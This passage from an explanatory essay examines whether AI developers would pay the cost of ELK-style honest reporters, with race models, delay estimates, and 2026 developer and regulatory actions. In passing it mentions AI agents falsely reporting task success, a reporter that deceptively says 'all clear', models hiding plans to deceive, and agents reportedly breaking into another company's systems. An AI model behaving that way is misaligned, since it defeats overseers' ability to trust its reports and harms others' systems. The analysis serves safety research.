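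One reader replied that training already solves a similar problem. A language model learns to memorise some facts and derive others from a theory without anyone specifying which, and a search for explanations could follow the same balance. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find what improves the model's performance. A search for explanations must also reliably uncover a hidden plan to deceive, which may not improve performance, without working through everything else that doesn't improve it.

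In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC, apparently Christiano, said that ARC no longer plans to choose which of a model's behaviours to explain. It hopes that a model with a trillion parameters will have one explanation of about the same size, good enough to answer typical questions about the model. The explanation leaves out unimportant details, and the algorithm works them out when a question depends on them. This makes the explanation's size more predictable, but some of the computation then happens when questions are asked instead of during training.

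The answer leaves the problem unsolved for facts about the outside world, such as apples and the Moon. ARC would learn the facts needed to predict how well the model performs and hopes these will include everything the model could have learned. It has not tested this and plans to wait until it can explain models in purely computational settings, such as a Python interpreter.

Matolcsi also found it daunting that the search would have to begin with pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Pre-training probably uses most of the computation, and the developer would have to explain the model's general abilities before knowing which behaviours would matter later.

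He put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about 0%, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano's figure in 2026 was at the bottom of their range, but he now expects the question to be settled sooner than he once did. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

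## Would developers in a race pay the cost?

As markovial explains, Christiano distinguishes two responses to an alignment tax. Companies and governments can pay it by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until they have aligned it. Or researchers can reduce it by advancing the kinds of AI that are already easier to align, or by making other kinds easier to align. ELK is an attempt to reduce the tax, because ARC set its cost limit so low that developers would have little to pay.

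The less researchers reduce the tax, the larger the tax developers must be willing to accept. Christiano has said that more depends on how people behave than on how much technical research they do in advance, but that behaviour is much harder to change. It would take very little effort to do ten percent more research, but an enormous effort to change behaviour by as much.

He blamed competition for most of the difficulty, because whoever progresses faster tends to end up with a larger share of the world's resources. He guessed that without competition about a third of the problem might remain, because people would still want to get richer quickly.

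### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competition as n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

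A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution gains a team one point. If µ is 10, differences in capability will usually outweigh that point, so a team gains little by taking risks. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking enough risk.

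Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival winning. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected utility by ε/n. These effects balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

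The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. But more rivals make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

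The risk is also higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The strongest team can therefore take full precautions if its lead is large, but it takes hardly any if a rival is close behind.

The model also shows why reducing the tax could help so much. Halving the cost of complete safety, which the model fixes at one point, has the same effect as doubling µ, because capability then counts for twice as much by comparison. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Halving the enmity between the teams instead would reduce it by the same amount. If complete safety cost 0.4 points, every team would choose it without any agreement.

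These percentages are not forecasts, because teams in the model know exactly how much safety each precaution provides, while real developers disagree about the risk and have no way to get a reporter they know is honest. The model also has a single winner, whereas Christiano expects early developers of powerful AI to have competitors whose systems are almost as good. Those developers would have little time to spare, so it matters how many days a reporter would delay them.

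### How much delay would the extra cost cause?

A developer can make up for an extra cost by waiting until AI becomes cheaper to build or run. Suppose the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and a reporter adds a fraction x to it. After t years, the total is (1 + x)/gᵗ times the original cost. Setting this equal to 1 gives the delay:

delay in years = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer could make up for a 10% increase in cost in about 14 days, a 20% increase in 26 days and a doubling in 99 days.

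But Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that this is the cost of using a model to reach a particular benchmark score. It is therefore a better guide to the cost of questioning a reporter in a finished product than to the cost of training. The decline also slows as a capability ages, from about 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. At those rates, falling costs would offset an extra 10% in about 8 days for a new capability and 23 days for an older one. Part of the early fall may come from developers lowering a high introductory price, in which case their own costs fall more slowly.

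Estimates for training vary more. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the cost of developing a model falls about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests 16- to 60-fold for developers catching up with an existing capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold.

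The table converts the added costs from earlier sections at three rates.

| Added cost | 3-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (ARC's hope for training one reporter) | 32 days | 14 days | 8 days |
| 20% (the same reporter at twice the cost) | 61 days | 26 days | 16 days |
| 60% (five reporters asked cheap questions) | 156 days | 67 days | 42 days |
| 100% (explaining the model during training) | 230 days | 99 days | 62 days |
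| 500% (an explanation that takes five times as long as training) | 595 days | 255 days | 160 days |

The threefold rate is the most cautious of these for a developer at the frontier, but it is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A developer whose computing budget stayed the same might therefore gain less by waiting than the threefold rate implies.

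According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, each year's model gets the equivalent of 15 times as much computation as the previous year's. A developer whose computing budget grew as fast as its rivals' would fall only about 13 days behind if alignment increased the computation it needed by 10%, and about 93 days behind if alignment doubled it.

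A different calculation gives a similar answer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American developers should be about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers if they have 16 times as much computation. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 99 days. Needing 10% more computation would then delay a developer by about 14 days.

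If AI improves at the same rate for everyone, a developer that spends an extra 10% on every model gets each one two weeks later than it otherwise would, and the delay doesn't accumulate. The delay could grow if developers use each model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a similar delay as an experimental rule, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving capabilities.

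*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates a delay of about two weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The delays are fairly short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A reporter that held up each model by 14 days might have a similar effect, though it would also take computation away from research.

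The formula can't convert lost capability into days, because it works only when more computation or a later start can recover what the developer gave up. If the reporter can never confirm that the best plans are acceptable, the developer still can't accept them after waiting, even though the AI becomes cheaper.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers have accepted delays longer than some of those in the table. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons, which were mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few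 months apart. Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic had given up time before. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise sceptical of the company, describes how Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a significant part of the company's several-month lead.

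OpenAI has also accepted delays. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company had to pause model training because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

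Other decisions suggest that developers will not commit to slowing down on their own. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that critics were citing Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Tech Trenches describes a later pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

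RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that such a position can be rational. Suppose a careful developer thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if that developer leads the race, and a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. The developer should then accept costs that make its AI safer, but not costs so high that the rival takes the lead. By this reasoning, even a developer that cares only about safety would refuse a high enough cost.

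If Anthropic's delay sets the company back by six weeks, the delay is equivalent to adding 13% to the cost of training at the threefold rate, or 34% at the 13-fold rate. ARC's hoped-for 10% would then be well within what the company has shown it is willing to accept. But Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Two or three days is equivalent to adding only about 0.6% to 2% to the cost of training, much less than ARC's 10%.

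Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check even the six weeks. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see training begin. Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its chips to a later stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month, which is some evidence against this because a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also listed slower progress relative to competitors as a risk of safety measures.

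While Anthropic waits to pretrain a model, its chips can do other work, whereas questioning a reporter about every episode uses computation, and uses more as the developer trains on more episodes. A developer can also choose when to delay, perhaps when it has a comfortable lead or when improving security would protect its own property. It would have to keep questioning a reporter even when a rival was about to overtake it.

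Screening conversations for misuse is a closer comparison, because it requires extra computation with every use. Anthropic was apparently willing to add some computation to every conversation, but it worked hard to reduce the amount from about 24% to about 1%. It would be encouraging if a developer could make a similar reduction for a reporter without making it less honest. The danger is that the developer could easily measure the reduction, but could not easily check whether the answers were still honest.

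In 2022 Christiano predicted that developers would put between 5% and 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected them to delay by three to six months if the risks were significant but subtle, and by one or two years in a typical case of serious danger. At the threefold yearly rate, a delay of three to six months would make up for an added training cost of about 32% to 73%. Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, expected investment of only 1% to 5%, and doubted that much of it would go to useful work.

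The delays of 2026 show that developers will sometimes give up weeks or months, but nobody has yet asked them to pay for an honest reporter. In Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler calls temporary changes of pace a good first step and asks for slowdowns that are predictable and that outsiders can verify. Paying for an honest reporter would also fall short of that standard if a developer could stop whenever it liked.

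### Could honest reports pay for themselves?

Developers would need less persuading if an honest reporter made their products better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment methods make AI more capable, and so have a negative tax. The main example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was safer and far more useful after this training, and the leading companies all adopted the method, probably for commercial reasons. The article also cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that alignment training made large models more capable, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

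An honest reporter could pay for itself in a similar way. Suppose an AI agent costs $5 to run per task and wrongly reports success on 5% of tasks, and each unnoticed failure costs the customer $50. These failures would cost an average of $2.50 per task. A reporter that caught half of them would save $1.25 per task. If it added 10%, or 50 cents, to the running cost, the customer would still be 75 cents better off.

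Customers would pay for this because they eventually find out when a task has failed. A human simulator that caught the same failures for 10 cents would be a better buy, even if it answered "all clear" whenever a plan fooled every human observer. ELK is meant for those cases, but customers never discover them, so a developer could not easily charge extra for an honest reporter that did.

Readers of the article raised related objections. One concerns an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of each action before taking it. This makes the agent more effective, but checking whether the consequences are ethical takes slightly longer than checking only whether the action will work. A developer that wanted only performance could skip the ethical check, so the tax would be small but positive. Customers may also see an aligned system's refusals as a loss.

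Another reader argues that alignment research might make most AI more useful while the easiest powerful AI to build remained dangerous. The article's writers accept this point. They want researchers to look for methods that companies would have to adopt to stay competitive, but they don't claim that every safe method will be one.

A reputation for safety can also offset part of the cost by helping a developer recruit. Amodei describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He finds that those companies then take much more interest in the practice, and that customers and the press can have a similar effect. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes this but notes that candidates might name a practice just to fit in. Anthropic's efforts to lead on safety also encourage its rivals to build powerful AI faster.

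Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. A company may therefore gain goodwill by announcing a safety measure. But goodwill depends on what people can see, and they could not see whether an AI's reports of what it knows were honest.

### Could rules make a larger cost payable?

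Axios compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies likewise say that competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

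A rule that made every developer pay could remove much of this pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) notes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. In a later essay, he proposes a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Adding 20% to training costs would cause roughly the same delay at the threefold rate, so at least one chief executive has asked for a rule that would slow developers about as much as a moderately expensive reporter would.

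The existing agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is less demanding. It is a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. According to Amodei, the accord also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the same access as employees.

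Auditors could check whether a developer was running a reporter. If a rule required 20 questions about each episode in a 5% sample of training episodes, an auditor could choose episodes at random, look for the 20 answers, and compare the computation used with the developer's accounts. The developer could not then quietly stop asking questions when a rival caught up.

But a good human simulator could pass every test the auditor could judge, so a developer under competitive pressure would have reason to choose the cheapest reporter that satisfied the auditor. The rule could raise every developer's costs without improving safety, at least until researchers could tell an honest reporter from a simulator.

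*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* raises similar doubts about audits in general. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little, and a test achieves nothing if failing it has no consequences. Companies have also given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The race model gives another reason to limit what evaluators share. If they told every developer how capable its rivals were, the leaders might cut their precautions to stay ahead. Evaluators could instead publish whether a developer had followed the safety rules and keep its progress confidential, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

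Under a national rule, American developers would still face foreign rivals. ChinaTalk puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. By the estimate that 16 times the computation is worth 13 months, a rule that added 10% to American training costs would give up about two weeks of that lead, and one that doubled them would give up a little over three months. A rule that added 500% would give up more than eight months, which is longer than the whole lead. The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and would also be slowed if those models arrived later.

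If these estimates are right, the United States could probably impose even a 100% tax without needing an agreement with China. Lifland, however, thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably need an international agreement. The disagreement is mainly about how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI. Using a reporter that already existed would delay developers by weeks or months, but finding one could take years.

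Any such rule would also become harder to enforce as training required less computation. *The Closing Window* describes how regulators could require safeguards for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. At the threefold rate, a model that takes a million chip-hours today would take about 12,000 in four years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover it. If someone could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, regulators would have no practical way to find every developer who had left out the reporter.
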